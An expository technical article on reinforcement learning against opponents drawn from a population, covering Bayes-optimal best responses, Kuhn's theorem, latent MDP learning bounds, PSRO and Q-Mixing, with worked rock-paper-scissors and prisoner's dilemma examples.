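# Reinforcement learning against a population of opponents: opponent modelling and best responses to mixtures of policies

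## The problem of an opponent drawn from a distribution

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more reward. Much of the theory assumes that the program's environment follows fixed rules. In a game, the environment includes other players, and a move that wins against one may lose against another. In a common version of this problem, the learner practises against an opponent drawn at random from a set for each match, without being told which one. "Opponent" here means any other player, including a partner who wants the same outcome as the learner.

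Repeated rock-paper-scissors is a small example with real data. In the early 2000s the games researcher Darse Billings ran two programming competitions in which each match lasted 1,000 rounds. A program could read every earlier move of the match but had no other information about its opponent's identity. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, collected 43 of these programs and scored a player by its average result against an opponent picked uniformly at random from them at the start of the match. Some of the 43 are trivial. One always plays rock, and another, Copybot, plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's previous move. Others, such as Greenberg, the winner of the second competition, maintain many predictors.

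A player who chooses at random in every round breaks even on average against all 43 opponents. Greenberg averages 288 points per match, with a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1. To earn those points, a program has to work out from the moves how its current opponent behaves, early enough to exploit it.

### The setting in symbols

The general model is the partially observed stochastic game, and the usual reference is *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004). With two players, the game is in some state s, the learner chooses an action a and the opponent chooses an action b. The learner receives a reward r(s, a, b), and the game moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). Each player receives an observation that may reveal only part of the state, so the learner must base its actions on its history, h = (o₀, a₀, o₁,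 a₁, …, oₜ), the list of its own observations and actions so far.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a after each history h. The return is the sum of the learner's rewards over an episode (one match), often with later rewards discounted. J(π, μ) is the expected return when the learner follows π and the opponent follows μ.

Now let the opponent population be μ₁, …, μₙ. A mixture σ assigns a probability σ(k) to each member. Before the episode chance draws k, the opponent identity, and the opponent then follows μₖ to the end. The learner's expected return against the mixture is

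J(π, σ) = Σₖ σ(k) J(π, μₖ),

and a policy is a best response to σ if no other policy makes this number larger. (Over all policies that may use the history, the maximiser is the Bayes-optimal policy.) This is the definition that Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, use for competitive games. It recurs with small changes across the literature. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes all the opponent's policies equally likely. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, study pursuers who chase an evader of unknown sophistication, with a known prior over its level of reasoning.

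### Absorbing the opponent into the environment

Suppose first that there is only one possible opponent, μ, and that it looks only at the current state, which both players can see. Its choices are then just another source of chance. Averaging over them gives new transition probabilities and new rewards in which the opponent no longer appears:

P_μ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

r_μ(s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) r(s, a, b)

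The remaining problem is a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem, so any reinforcement learning method applies to it. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove that the best response to such a memoryless opponent also needs no memory. If the opponent remembers the last K steps, the same construction works once the state includes those steps, and the learner needs no more than a K-step memory. Copybot has a memory of one round. A learner who has just played rock knows that Copybot will play paper next, so it plays scissors, then paper, then rock, and wins every round after the first.

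This construction fails in one respect when the opponent is drawn at random, because each member of the population induces its own decision process and the learner does not know which one it is in. The state of the combined problem consists of the game state, any recent history the opponents use, and the opponent's identity k. The learner can observe everything except k, which stays fixed during the episode. Zhu and Lin show that finding a best response to the mixture amounts to solving this partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent problem with a hidden variable.

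Averaging the members' action probabilities into one opponent who randomises afresh in every round removes the hidden variable, but it produces a different opponent. Suppose that in a 1,000-round match of rock-paper-scissors, half the opponents always play rock and half always play scissors. A learner who opens with rock earns half a point on average in the first round, sees what the other side played, and wins the remaining 999 rounds, for an expected total of 999.5 points. Against a single opponent who tosses a coin between rock and scissors each round, the history contains no information about the next move, so the best reply is to play rock throughout, for an expected total of 500.

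Zhu and Lin state a theorem that the mixture and its round-by-round average are worth the same to the learner in a repeated one-state game with memoryless opponents. But they write the learner's policy as a single distribution over actions that doesn't depend on history, so their derivation covers only a learner who ignores the past. Such a learner gets 500 in both cases.

The mixture can validly be replaced by one opponent, and a good deal of later work relies on this. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) uses Kuhn's theorem, a classical result in game theory, by which a random draw among whole policies is equivalent to a single policy that randomises at each step, provided that players forget nothing and the policy's probabilities may depend on the history. In the example, the equivalent opponent tosses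 a coin once and repeats the result for the rest of the match. Its behaviour now depends on the past instead of on a hidden variable, so a learner that cannot remember the past still loses the 499.5 points.

### Average, each member, worst member

"Playing well against the population" can mean several things, and authors do not always say which they mean. Lanctot and colleagues give the following figures, in points per match, for three of the rock-paper-scissors programs.

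| Program | Average against the population | Loss to its worst opponent in the population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| Phasenbott | 232.25 | 111.71 |
| Shofar | 152.01 | 16.87 |

Phasenbott, which switches to whichever of its policies is currently scoring best, easily beats Shofar on average but does far worse than Shofar against its worst opponent. The better program depends on whether the aim is a high average over the mixture or protection against the worst member.

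A more demanding aim is to do as well against every member as a specialist in that member would. The shortfall is measured by regret, which is the return of the best response to an opponent minus the learner's return. A policy with zero regret against every member would be optimal for any weights, but it may not exist. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. Two players each reach for one of two objects, once and at the same moment, and succeed only if they take different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, so any policy has positive regret with at least one of them. The same aim was nearly attainable in the rock-or-scissors match because the learner could identify the opponent after one round and use that knowledge in the remaining 999, whereas here the learner must make its only move before it can identify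 its partner.

Suppose the learner takes the second object with probability p, so that it succeeds with probability p beside the first kind of partner and 1 − p beside the second. If 70% of partners are of the first kind, p = 1 gives the highest average success rate, 0.7, but the learner always fails with the other 30%. Setting p = ½ gives the highest guaranteed success rate, 0.5 with either partner, but lowers the average by 0.2.

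*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) distinguishes two versions of the worst case, the lowest return and the highest regret. The difference matters when no learner can do well with some of the opponents. Suppose the second partner drops the object four times out of five, so that nobody can succeed with it more than 20% of the time. Maximising the lowest return now means p = 1/6, so the learner mostly accommodates the clumsy partner and succeeds one time in six with either. Minimising the highest regret means p = 5/6, which keeps most of the return available with the competent partner and gives up little with the other. Villin and colleagues recommend maximising the lowest return where results below some threshold are unacceptable, as in surgery, and minimising the highest regret where the aim is to avoid falling far short of what was possible.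 The distinction disappears for averages because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the best-response term in the regret does not depend on what the learner does, so the policy with the highest average return also has the lowest average regret.

The worst-case aim is closely related to the mixture problem. Villin and colleagues show that, for a finite population, maximising the lowest return is equivalent to a game in which nature picks the weights σ to minimise the learner's return. The solution's return under the worst weights is a lower bound on its return under any others. A policy trained on one arbitrary set of weights, typically uniform, has no such guarantee.

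None of this covers opponents outside the population. A policy's exploitability is the most that any opponent can win from it, which is a stricter standard than its loss to the most damaging member of the population. When Lanctot and colleagues trained reinforcement learning algorithms to beat each program in the population, the algorithms won 420 points per match on average, while the most damaging program already in the population won 316.

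### What can change after training

Suppose training has given the learner a good response to σ, but the learner then enters a match that σ no longer describes correctly.

The mildest change is in the weights, when the same opponents appear in different proportions. Each J(π, μₖ) stays the same and only the average changes, though it can change a lot. In the two-object task, the policy that earned 0.7 earns 0.3 if the proportions swap. The learner has still already played against every opponent it will face, so *Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* (2020) treats the change as a transfer problem, in which knowledge acquired against each opponent separately should carry over to the new proportions.

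A new opponent is a harder case, because the training objective contains no term for it. How much of the training carries over depends on what the new opponent shares with the old population. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the moves of 30 of their programs, chosen at random. It predicted 69% of moves correctly in games among those 30 and 56% in games among the held-out programs, compared with 33% for guessing. The programs evidently had habits in common, perhaps because many of their programmers had similar ideas. But prediction is only part of playing well, and programs in a different population might share fewer habits.

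An opponent that learns or adapts within the match, as many of the competition programs do, is formally still one fixed policy. Zhu and Lin point out that a strategy that changes its choices as observations accumulate is a single rule from histories to actions. If that rule is in the population and starts afresh each episode, the formulas above apply to it unchanged. *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (2024) models an opponent that switches among known policies during play, with fixed transition probabilities. The identity k then varies over time, but the problem is still a POMDP.

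The setting changes when the opponent's learning carries over from one episode to the next, or follows a method absent from the population. The learner's behaviour in one episode then affects which opponent it meets in later ones, which a fixed σ cannot express. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) lists adaptive partners as a separate variation of the ad hoc teamwork problem for this kind of reason. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li et al., 2026) deliberately excludes them by keeping the partner's policy fixed throughout the interaction, so that any improvement must come from the learner.

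### Fictitious play, PSRO and ad hoc teamwork

Best responses to mixtures first served as a means of computing equilibria. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly answers the average of everything the other has played so far, and in two-player zero-sum games these averages approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the idea to games too large for exact calculation. Their procedure, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts from a small population, often a single random policy for each player, and loops through four steps:

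1. Play the policies in the population against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Compute from the table a mixture over each player's policies.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against the other side's mixture, drawing one opponent policy at the start of every episode.
4. Add the new policies to the population and return to step 1.

The choice in step 2 determines which older method the loop reproduces. Equal weight on all earlier policies gives fictitious play. All the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response, which cycles forever in one-shot rock-paper-scissors, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. An equilibrium of the table gives the double oracle algorithm. Starting from rock, this algorithm adds paper, finds that paper is the equilibrium of the two-move game, adds scissors, and arrives at playing each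 move with probability one third.

PSRO solves the problem of this section repeatedly, in step 3. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, this step requires a prohibitive amount of computation when there are many players or the simulator is slow. However, PSRO solves the problem only for the mixtures that arise during training. Liu and colleagues observe that a player trained this way may have no optimal reply even to an opponent that draws from the same population with mixture weights known in advance.

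A second line of work began with ad hoc teamwork, the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with unfamiliar partners without prior arrangement. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the problem to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues turned it into a formal challenge in 2010 in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. Mirsky and colleagues reduce it to three assumptions: the learner cannot coordinate with its partners in advance, it cannot change their policies, and they all share an objective, though some may also have goals of their own.

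Stone and colleagues proposed a test that amounts to a draw from a population, though they did not call it that. The examiner picks a task and a competent team at random, removes one member, tries each of two candidate agents in the vacant place, and repeats. The candidate with the higher total score is the better partner. This makes average performance the criterion, so a disastrous match with a rare teammate counts only in proportion to how often it occurs.

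## Optimal play when the opponent's identity is hidden

In the rock-or-scissors match above, the learner identified the opponent after one round and gave up almost no reward to do so. Usually the evidence is noisier, or the learner has to give up more reward to get it. The general method is to keep a probability for each identity, update these probabilities as observations arrive, and choose each action based on both the reward it brings and the information it produces.

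### The posterior and the value recursion

Let β(k) be the learner's current probability that its opponent is μₖ. Before play, β equals the mixture σ. Suppose the learner takes action a after history h and then observes o, and let Pₖ(o | h, a) be the probability of that observation if the opponent is μₖ. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

β′(k) = β(k) Pₖ(o | h, a) / Σⱼ β(j) Pⱼ(o | h, a).

The learner chose a based only on h, so its choice gives no evidence about k, and its own action probabilities don't appear in the update. If both players see the whole game state and each other's actions, the identities differ only in the probability they give the opponent's latest action b, so μₖ(b | h) can replace Pₖ(o | h, a). If part of the game state is also hidden, as cards are in poker, the learner has to keep joint probabilities for the state and the identity.

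Suppose one rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock 60% of the time, another plays it 30% of the time, and the learner initially considers them equally likely. Each rock doubles the odds that the learner is facing the first opponent, so the probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one rock and to 4/5 after two. Any other move multiplies the odds by 4/7.

The best achievable return from any point onwards satisfies

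V(h, β) = maxₐ Σₖ β(k) [ rₖ(h, a) + Σₒ Pₖ(o | h, a) V(hao, β′) ],

where rₖ(h, a) is the expected immediate reward against opponent k, hao is the history extended by the action and the observation, and β′ is the posterior after o. V is zero once the episode is over, so the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. A policy that picks a maximising action after every history is Bayes-optimal.

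If the opponents are memoryless and the state is visible, the current state s can replace h, and the pair (s, β) contains everything the learner needs. Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat this pair as the state of a new decision process. They note that a Bayes-optimal learner gathers information about the other players if and only if this raises its expected reward within the episode. The recursion therefore needs no separate exploration bonus. An action that earns little now can still be best because the posteriors it leads to let later actions earn more.

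### Kuhn's theorem

Section 1 mentioned that one opponent whose behaviour depends on the history can stand in for a mixture. In a game where both players see everything, the stand-in is easy to write down:

μ̄(b | h) = Σₖ βₕ(k) μₖ(b | h),

where βₕ is the posterior after history h. This is the learner's own forecast of the next action, read as a policy.

For fixed learner actions, the mixture produces the opponent actions b₁, …, bₜ with probability Σₖ σ(k) μₖ(b₁ | h₁) ⋯ μₖ(bₜ | hₜ). By Bayes' rule, μ̄(bₜ | hₜ) equals this sum divided by the same sum for the first t − 1 actions. When we multiply μ̄'s probabilities over all t steps, each denominator cancels the previous numerator, leaving the full sum. The mixture and μ̄ therefore give every history the same probability, whatever policy the learner follows. Every learner policy earns the same expected return against both, so they have the same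 best responses.

Kuhn's 1953 theorem also covers games with private information. The lecture notes *Games in Extensive Form* give the construction. The probability of an action is the total weight of the complete plans that could have led the player to its present situation and that choose that action, divided by the total weight of all plans that could have led there. In poker, that situation includes the opponent's private cards, so the weights inside the stand-in policy are no longer the learner's posterior, but the equivalence still holds.

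The theorem requires perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets its own earlier moves or what it knew when it made them. The same notes give an example where the theorem fails without it. A player chooses left or right twice, and has forgotten the first move by the time it makes the second. A mixture of the plans "left, left" and "right, right" never produces "left, right", but a player who randomises separately at each move, with some chance of either direction, will sometimes play "left, right".

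When Bighashdel and colleagues apply the theorem to PSRO, they write the stand-in's action probabilities as a function of the state s alone, assuming that s already contains the relevant history. A program can easily violate this assumption by storing only the current board position in s, which turns the stand-in back into the memoryless coin-tosser from the previous section.

### What a hidden identity costs

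Write Vₖ for the best return against opponent k when the learner knows it is facing k, and V(σ) for the best return against the mixture:

Vₖ = max_π J(π, μₖ), V(σ) = max_π Σₖ σ(k) J(π, μₖ).

For any fixed policy, the expected return is a weighted sum of the numbers J(π, μₖ), so it is linear in the weights. V(σ) is the maximum of these linear functions, which makes it convex. In detail, let σ = λσ₁ + (1 − λ)σ₂ with λ between 0 and 1, and let π* be a best response to σ. Then

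V(σ) = λ J(π*, σ₁) + (1 − λ) J(π*, σ₂) ≤ λ V(σ₁) + (1 − λ) V(σ₂),

because π* cannot do better against σ₁ or σ₂ than their own best responses do.

The upper bound follows in the same way. Any mixture is a weighted average of certainties, each of which puts all its weight on one opponent, so

V(σ) ≤ Σₖ σ(k) Vₖ.

The right-hand side is the average return of a learner that knows the opponent's identity before play. The difference between the two sides is the average regret of the Bayes-optimal policy, which is the return it loses on average by not knowing who the opponent is. This regret is zero exactly when a single policy is a best response to every opponent with positive weight. A learner can approach that condition in a long match if it can recognise the opponent early without losing much return.

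Convexity also settles whether a hint can hurt. Suppose the learner receives a noisy scouting report before the match. Its posterior after the report varies, but averages out to σ, so by convexity the average value after the report is at least V(σ). (This assumes that the opponents don't change their behaviour because the learner has been informed.)

A crude lower bound also holds if rewards are never negative. The learner can pick the opponent with the largest σ(k)Vₖ and play the best response to it throughout. With n opponents, this earns at least 1/n of the known-identity average. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of this guarantee for policies without memory. The bound is weak for a large population, but the learner can achieve it without inferring which opponent it faces.

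### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose a learner plays ten rounds against one opponent. With probability p, the opponent always cooperates. Otherwise it plays tit for tat, cooperating in round 1 and then copying the learner's previous move.

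The learner earns 50 against a known cooperator by defecting in every round. It earns 32 against a known tit-for-tat player by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, when the opponent can no longer retaliate.

If the learner doesn't know which opponent it has, it learns nothing about the opponent's identity by cooperating, because both opponents cooperate in return. The posterior stays at p, and cooperating until the last round earns 32 against either. Defecting in round 1 earns 5 against either and reveals which opponent the learner has in round 2, when the cooperator cooperates and tit for tat defects. But the learner must choose its second move before it sees the opponent's.

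The recursion decides that second move. Against a known tit-for-tat player with m rounds left, the best total is 3m + 2 if it is about to cooperate and, for m of at least 2, 3m − 1 if it is about to defect. If the learner cooperates in round 2, then:

- against the cooperator it gets 3 now and 40 from the last eight rounds;
- against tit for tat it gets 0 now and 26 later.

If the agent defects again in round 2, it scores 5 in that round and 40 in the remaining rounds against the cooperator, or 1 and 23 against tit for tat. Adding the 5 points from round 1 gives the following totals for the candidates.

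| Plan | Against the cooperator | Against tit for tat | Expected total | Optimal when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate until the last round, then defect | 32 | 32 | 32 | p ≤ 1/17 |
| Defect, cooperate, then act on what was seen | 48 | 31 | 31 + 17p | 1/17 ≤ p ≤ 1/2 |
| Defect twice, then act on what was seen | 50 | 29 | 29 + 21p | p ≥ 1/2 |

Delaying the single defection doesn't help, because each round of delay loses 2 points against the cooperator and gains nothing against tit for tat. The best value is therefore the largest of the three expressions in the fourth column, which is a convex, piecewise linear function of p with bends at 1/17 and 1/2.

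If the learner knew the opponent's identity, it would average 32 + 18p points. At p = 1/2 that is 41, while the optimum with the identity hidden is 39.5. This gap of 1.5 points is the largest for any p. It is small because one test identifies the opponent, and the learner loses only a point or two by testing if the opponent is tit for tat. But most of what the learner scores above 32 depends on being able to react. A learner that had to fix all ten moves in advance could average at most 34 at p = 1/2.

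The threshold for probing is low because the learner has eight rounds to use what it learns. In a match of T rounds, for T of at least 3, the threshold is 1/(2T − 3). With only three rounds, a probe is worthwhile if the probability that the opponent is the cooperator is above 1/3, and with a hundred rounds about half a percent is enough.

A learner that plays the best response to the most likely identity never uses the probing plan, because that plan is not a best response to either opponent. It is worth playing only when the learner is unsure which opponent it faces. Just below p = 1/2, a learner that ignores this uncertainty assumes tit for tat, cooperates, sees nothing that would change that assumption, and finishes with 32 points, about 7.5 short of the optimum. Zintgraf and colleagues object similarly to policies that act on one identity sampled from the posterior, because such policies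 cannot account for their own uncertainty.

In this example, the single opponent that replaces the mixture under Kuhn's theorem cooperates until the learner first defects. It then cooperates with probability p or defects with probability 1 − p, and for the rest of the match it plays like the type that would have made that move.

The example also shows that a learner can predict an opponent's play without identifying the opponent. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that in infinitely repeated games Bayesian updating eventually produces accurate predictions of future play, provided that the players' initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies in use. A learner with p below 1/17 predicts the opponent's moves perfectly for all ten rounds, yet it ends the match as uncertain about the opponent's identity as it began, because resolving that uncertainty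 would not raise its expected payoff.

### Learning the policy from experience

So far we have assumed that the learner knows every member of the population, its weight and the rules of the game. A reinforcement learner has to learn these from repeated episodes. With n memoryless opponents and a visible state, the problem is a latent Markov decision process, in which one of n decision processes, or contexts, is drawn at random for each episode and the learner isn't told which. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) lists strategy against a population of opponents among the applications of this model.

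Kwon and colleagues proved in 2021 that some latent decision processes with n contexts require at least on the order of (SA/n)ⁿ/ε² episodes to learn a policy whose return is within ε of optimal, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With SA = 100, the factor (SA/n)ⁿ is 3.2 million for five contexts and 10 billion for ten. Their hard example works like a combination lock. One sequence of n actions earns a reward, and only in one context. Every wrong sequence earns nothing and gives the learner no information, so it has little choice but to try them all. The transitions are deterministic, so the difficulty doesn't come from randomness in the game.

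Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, show that learning against hidden opponents is no easier in general than learning in a latent decision process with binary rewards. They build a game that imitates any such process. The learner and the opponent alternate moves, and the opponent's action determines what happens next, with probabilities set by the selected context. Each context becomes one memoryless opponent policy, and the game is modestly larger than the original process and twice as long. From this they derive a game of H steps, with a number of states and actions proportional to H, in which the opponent picks uniformly from H unknown memoryless policies. The learner's average shortfall per episode, compared with its best single memoryless policy, need not shrink until the number of episodes is exponential in H.

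A similar bound holds for an opponent with a fixed policy, even if that policy depends on the history. This is expected from Kuhn's theorem, because a single history-dependent policy can reproduce the behaviour of a mixture of policies.

It remained open whether any algorithm could come close to the 2021 lower bound. Without further assumptions, known methods needed a number of episodes exponential in the episode's length, which is much worse than the bound when there are few contexts and many steps. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) closed most of this gap. Its algorithm keeps every model consistent with the data so far and looks for a memoryless policy on which two of these models disagree. It then collects episodes by splicing such test policies together, discards the models that fit badly, and stops when no important disagreement remains. The number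 of episodes is polynomial in S, A and H, raised to the power 2n − 1. That power comes from a result about mixtures, which shows that two models with n contexts can be told apart by comparing how events at up to 2n − 1 points of an episode occur together.

With two contexts, the bound already contains S¹⁸A¹²H²¹, so the problem is tractable only in a loose sense. The bound shows that a long episode doesn't necessarily make learning infeasible, but it is too large to use for planning a training run.

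Repeated matrix games with memoryless opponents may be easier because they have only one state. They correspond to latent bandits, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose rewards depend on the hidden context. The number of samples needed by the algorithm in *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) is polynomial in the number of actions, plus a term of the form poly(n, H)^min(H, 2n − 1). The algorithm can therefore handle many actions, but a large number of contexts remains an obstacle.

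Learning also needs much less data when the contexts are easy to tell apart. Chen and colleagues assume that, for every state, action and pair of contexts, the probability of some event differs by at least δ between the two contexts. The chance of naming the wrong context after h steps is then at most n·exp(−δ²(h − 1)/2). For ten contexts, about 350 steps bring this below 1% when δ = 0.2, and fewer than 60 do when δ = 0.5. They prove that learning from a polynomial number of episodes is possible in general only if episodes are longer than roughly log(n/ε)/δ², and that slightly longer ones suffice.

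This assumption fails in the prisoner's dilemma example, where the two opponents are indistinguishable for as long as the learner cooperates. For such cases, Chen and colleagues give a weaker condition, which requires that an optimal policy separate the contexts and that the learner know a suitable exploratory policy beforehand. Defecting once is such a policy in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a complicated game the learner may not know one.

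### Revealing the identity after the episode

If the learner is told the context after each episode, the number of episodes it needs no longer grows exponentially with the number of contexts, n. In this setting, Kwon and colleagues (2021) bound the total shortfall over K episodes by order HS√(nAHK), assuming a planner that can solve a known model. The average shortfall therefore falls below ε after about nS²AH³/ε² episodes, which is linear in n. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) studies the same setting, which it calls "context in hindsight", and seeks bounds that depend less on episode length.

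The label helps because the learner can assign each episode to the right opponent and estimate that opponent's behaviour by counting. Without it, the learner has to infer the labels and the models from each other. Kwon and colleagues tested their algorithm with and without labels on random problems with seven contexts, 15 states, three actions and 30 steps. With labels, it converged to the optimal policy. Without them, it settled on a wrong model and a worse policy when it started from a random model, but did as well as with labels when it started from a good one.

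In simulated training, a trainer who draws the opponent from a stored population, as in step 3 of PSRO, knows which one was drawn and can record its label. The finished policy must still work from the history, because it won't have the label in a real match. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to partially observable problems in general. If the hidden states become visible after each training episode, the number of episodes needed is polynomial in the numbers of hidden states, observations and actions and in the episode's length. According to the paper, seeing the hidden state immediately, as a simulator allows, gives no significant further statistical advantage over seeing it at the end, since the policy being learned still depends on the history.

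If the learner already knows the opponents, a partial hint before the episode can't hurt, by the convexity argument. But if it is still learning them, the hint is a poor substitute for a full label afterwards. *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (2023) considers hints that are useless in, say, a quarter of episodes. Learning from those episodes alone can take exponentially long, so the learner has to experiment in episodes where the hint was good, and loses reward there. The resulting lower bound on the total shortfall over K episodes grows as K^(2/3), compared with √K when the label comes afterwards.

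The total shortfall still depends on the size of the population when the opponent reveals its policy after every episode. In this setting, Liu, Wang and Jin obtain a shortfall that grows as √K and, when there are many distinct policies, roughly in proportion to their number. They also give a one-state game in which the opponent draws from all 2ᴴ fixed sequences of two actions, and the learner scores only by matching the last action. The shortfall is again exponential in H, even though the opponent reveals its policy. However, the benchmark is harsh because it is a policy chosen in hindsight, which can memorise the sequences that happened to occur. Against the true mixture, the last action is equally likely to be either of the two, so no policy can expect more than half a point.

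The label also doesn't make the optimal policy easy to compute. Exact planning is PSPACE-hard even for a fully known latent decision process, so no efficient general method is believed to exist. This is partly because the learner may reach a different posterior after every history. A standard approximation evaluates the recursion on a grid of beliefs, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of contexts. Good separation makes planning only somewhat easier. The planner of Chen and colleagues takes time of order (SA) to the power 2log(n/ε)/δ², and they show that no general method can do much better under a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Liu, Wang and Jin prove a related result for opponents. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no polynomial-time algorithm can bring the average shortfall to zero at a polynomial rate, even when the learner knows the game and the opponent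 picks at random from a small known set of memoryless policies and reveals its choice after each episode.

Practical methods therefore approximate the recursion. Some train a network to estimate the posterior, while Q-Mixing averages values learned separately against each known opponent.

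## Averaging responses learned against each opponent separately

A learner can build a response to a mixture by training against one opponent at a time and combining the results afterwards. Smith, Anthony, Wang and Wellman do this in *Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents*, with a method they call Q-Mixing. They combine action values. The action value Qₖ(h, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a after history h and then plays as well as possible against opponent μₖ. The method has three steps:

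1. For each opponent in the population, train a separate network (a specialist) to estimate Qₖ, with that opponent in every episode.
2. At each move of a match, give each opponent a weight w(k). The weights can be the mixture σ, unchanged throughout the match, or the output of a classifier that predicts the opponent's identity from what the learner observes.
3. Compute Q̂(h, a) = Σₖ w(k) Qₖ(h, a) for every action, and take the action with the highest result.

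If the mixture changes, only the weights in step 2 have to change. Step 1 is also an easier learning problem than training against the mixture, because each specialist faces only one opponent and doesn't have to infer which one it is playing.

In a game with a single simultaneous move, the rule is exact. Action a earns Qₖ(a) = Σ_b μₖ(b) r(a, b) on average against μₖ. Against the mixture it earns

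Σₖ σ(k) Σ_b μₖ(b) r(a, b) = Σₖ σ(k) Qₖ(a),

so the action with the highest average value is a best response. The same argument covers the last decision of a longer episode, provided that the weights are the posterior at that point.

### Averaging values or action probabilities

*Strategic Knowledge Transfer* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2023) uses a one-move game to show that averaging the specialists' action probabilities can fail, although it is simpler than Q-Mixing because it requires no value estimates. In the game, action A earns 10 points against one opponent and loses 10 against the other, B does the reverse, and C earns 1 point against either. One specialist plays A and the other plays B. If the opponents are equally likely, the best response is C, but averaging the action probabilities cannot produce it because neither specialist plays C. Q-Mixing averages the specialists' values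 instead, which gives 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so it selects C.

Q-Mixing therefore depends on accurate values for actions that no specialist would choose. A specialist tries such actions only when it explores, so its estimates of their values may be poor in a large game.

HORIZON, the agent in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (Shih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), averages the action probabilities of four policy heads in one network. The heads are specialised towards aggressive, defensive, territorial and economic play. HORIZON plays Lux AI Season 3, a competition in which two fleets of spaceships meet in five consecutive matches on a map that each side sees only in part. Between matches, a classifier updates a posterior over the opponent's type, which provides the weights for the average. HORIZON won 72% of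 its matches, compared with 68% for a version without the policy mixture.

The A, B, C example applies less directly to HORIZON, because training adjusts all four heads together through the averaged policy. A head can therefore learn a compromise move that no pure specialist would make. Shih and colleagues did not test averaged values, so their result does not show which kind of averaging would work better in this game.

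### Why the average is too optimistic

Averaging values is only an approximation when play lasts several moves, because Qₖ(h, a) includes the return from playing perfectly against μₖ from the next move onwards. The average is therefore the expected return if the learner continues with the right specialist against each opponent, which it can do only if it knows the opponent's identity by the next move.

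The recursion in the previous section shows the size of the error. There, the value after the next observation o was V(hao, β′), the best return for a learner that holds the posterior β′. Q-Mixing replaces it with Vₖ(hao), the best return for a learner that knows it is facing opponent k. Even if the weights are exactly the posterior β, Q-Mixing overestimates the value of action a by

Σₒ P(o | h, a) [ Σₖ β′(k) Vₖ(hao) − V(hao, β′) ],

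where P(o | h, a) is the overall probability of the observation. The bracket is the cost of a hidden identity from the next move onwards. It is never negative, and it is zero if the observation reveals the opponent. Actions that leave the learner uncertain about something important therefore look better than they are, compared with actions that would settle the question.

Littman and colleagues introduced the same approximation in single-agent planning in 1995, under the name QMDP. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes QMDP as assuming that all partial observability disappears after one step. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that QMDP never underestimates the true value, and proposes a tighter alternative, the fast informed bound. This bound assumes that the learner finds out which hidden state it has just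 left, but not which one it has entered. If the opponent's identity is the only hidden variable, the two assumptions are equivalent, because the identity is the same before and after the move, so the fast informed bound is no tighter than QMDP.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls any reduction of uncertainty under QMDP "merely incidental". Smith, Anthony and Wellman isolate the problem in a small game. The opponent has settled on left or right, and the learner earns 1 point for matching it. Before choosing, the learner can give up 0.03 points to see the opponent's choice. With both opponents equally likely, the best response is to look, for a return of 0.97. Each specialist was trained against only one opponent, so it gains nothing by looking and values looking at 0.97 and passing at 1. Q-Mixing averages these values, so it also passes, and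 would do so for any deduction above zero. The learner can then only guess, for an expected return of 0.5.

A QMDP learner may still choose an informative action if that action has the highest average value without counting the information. In the A, B, C game, C is never the best action against a known opponent, but it has the highest average payoff across opponents. If C also revealed the opponent's identity in a longer game, the learner would get that information even though it played no part in the choice.

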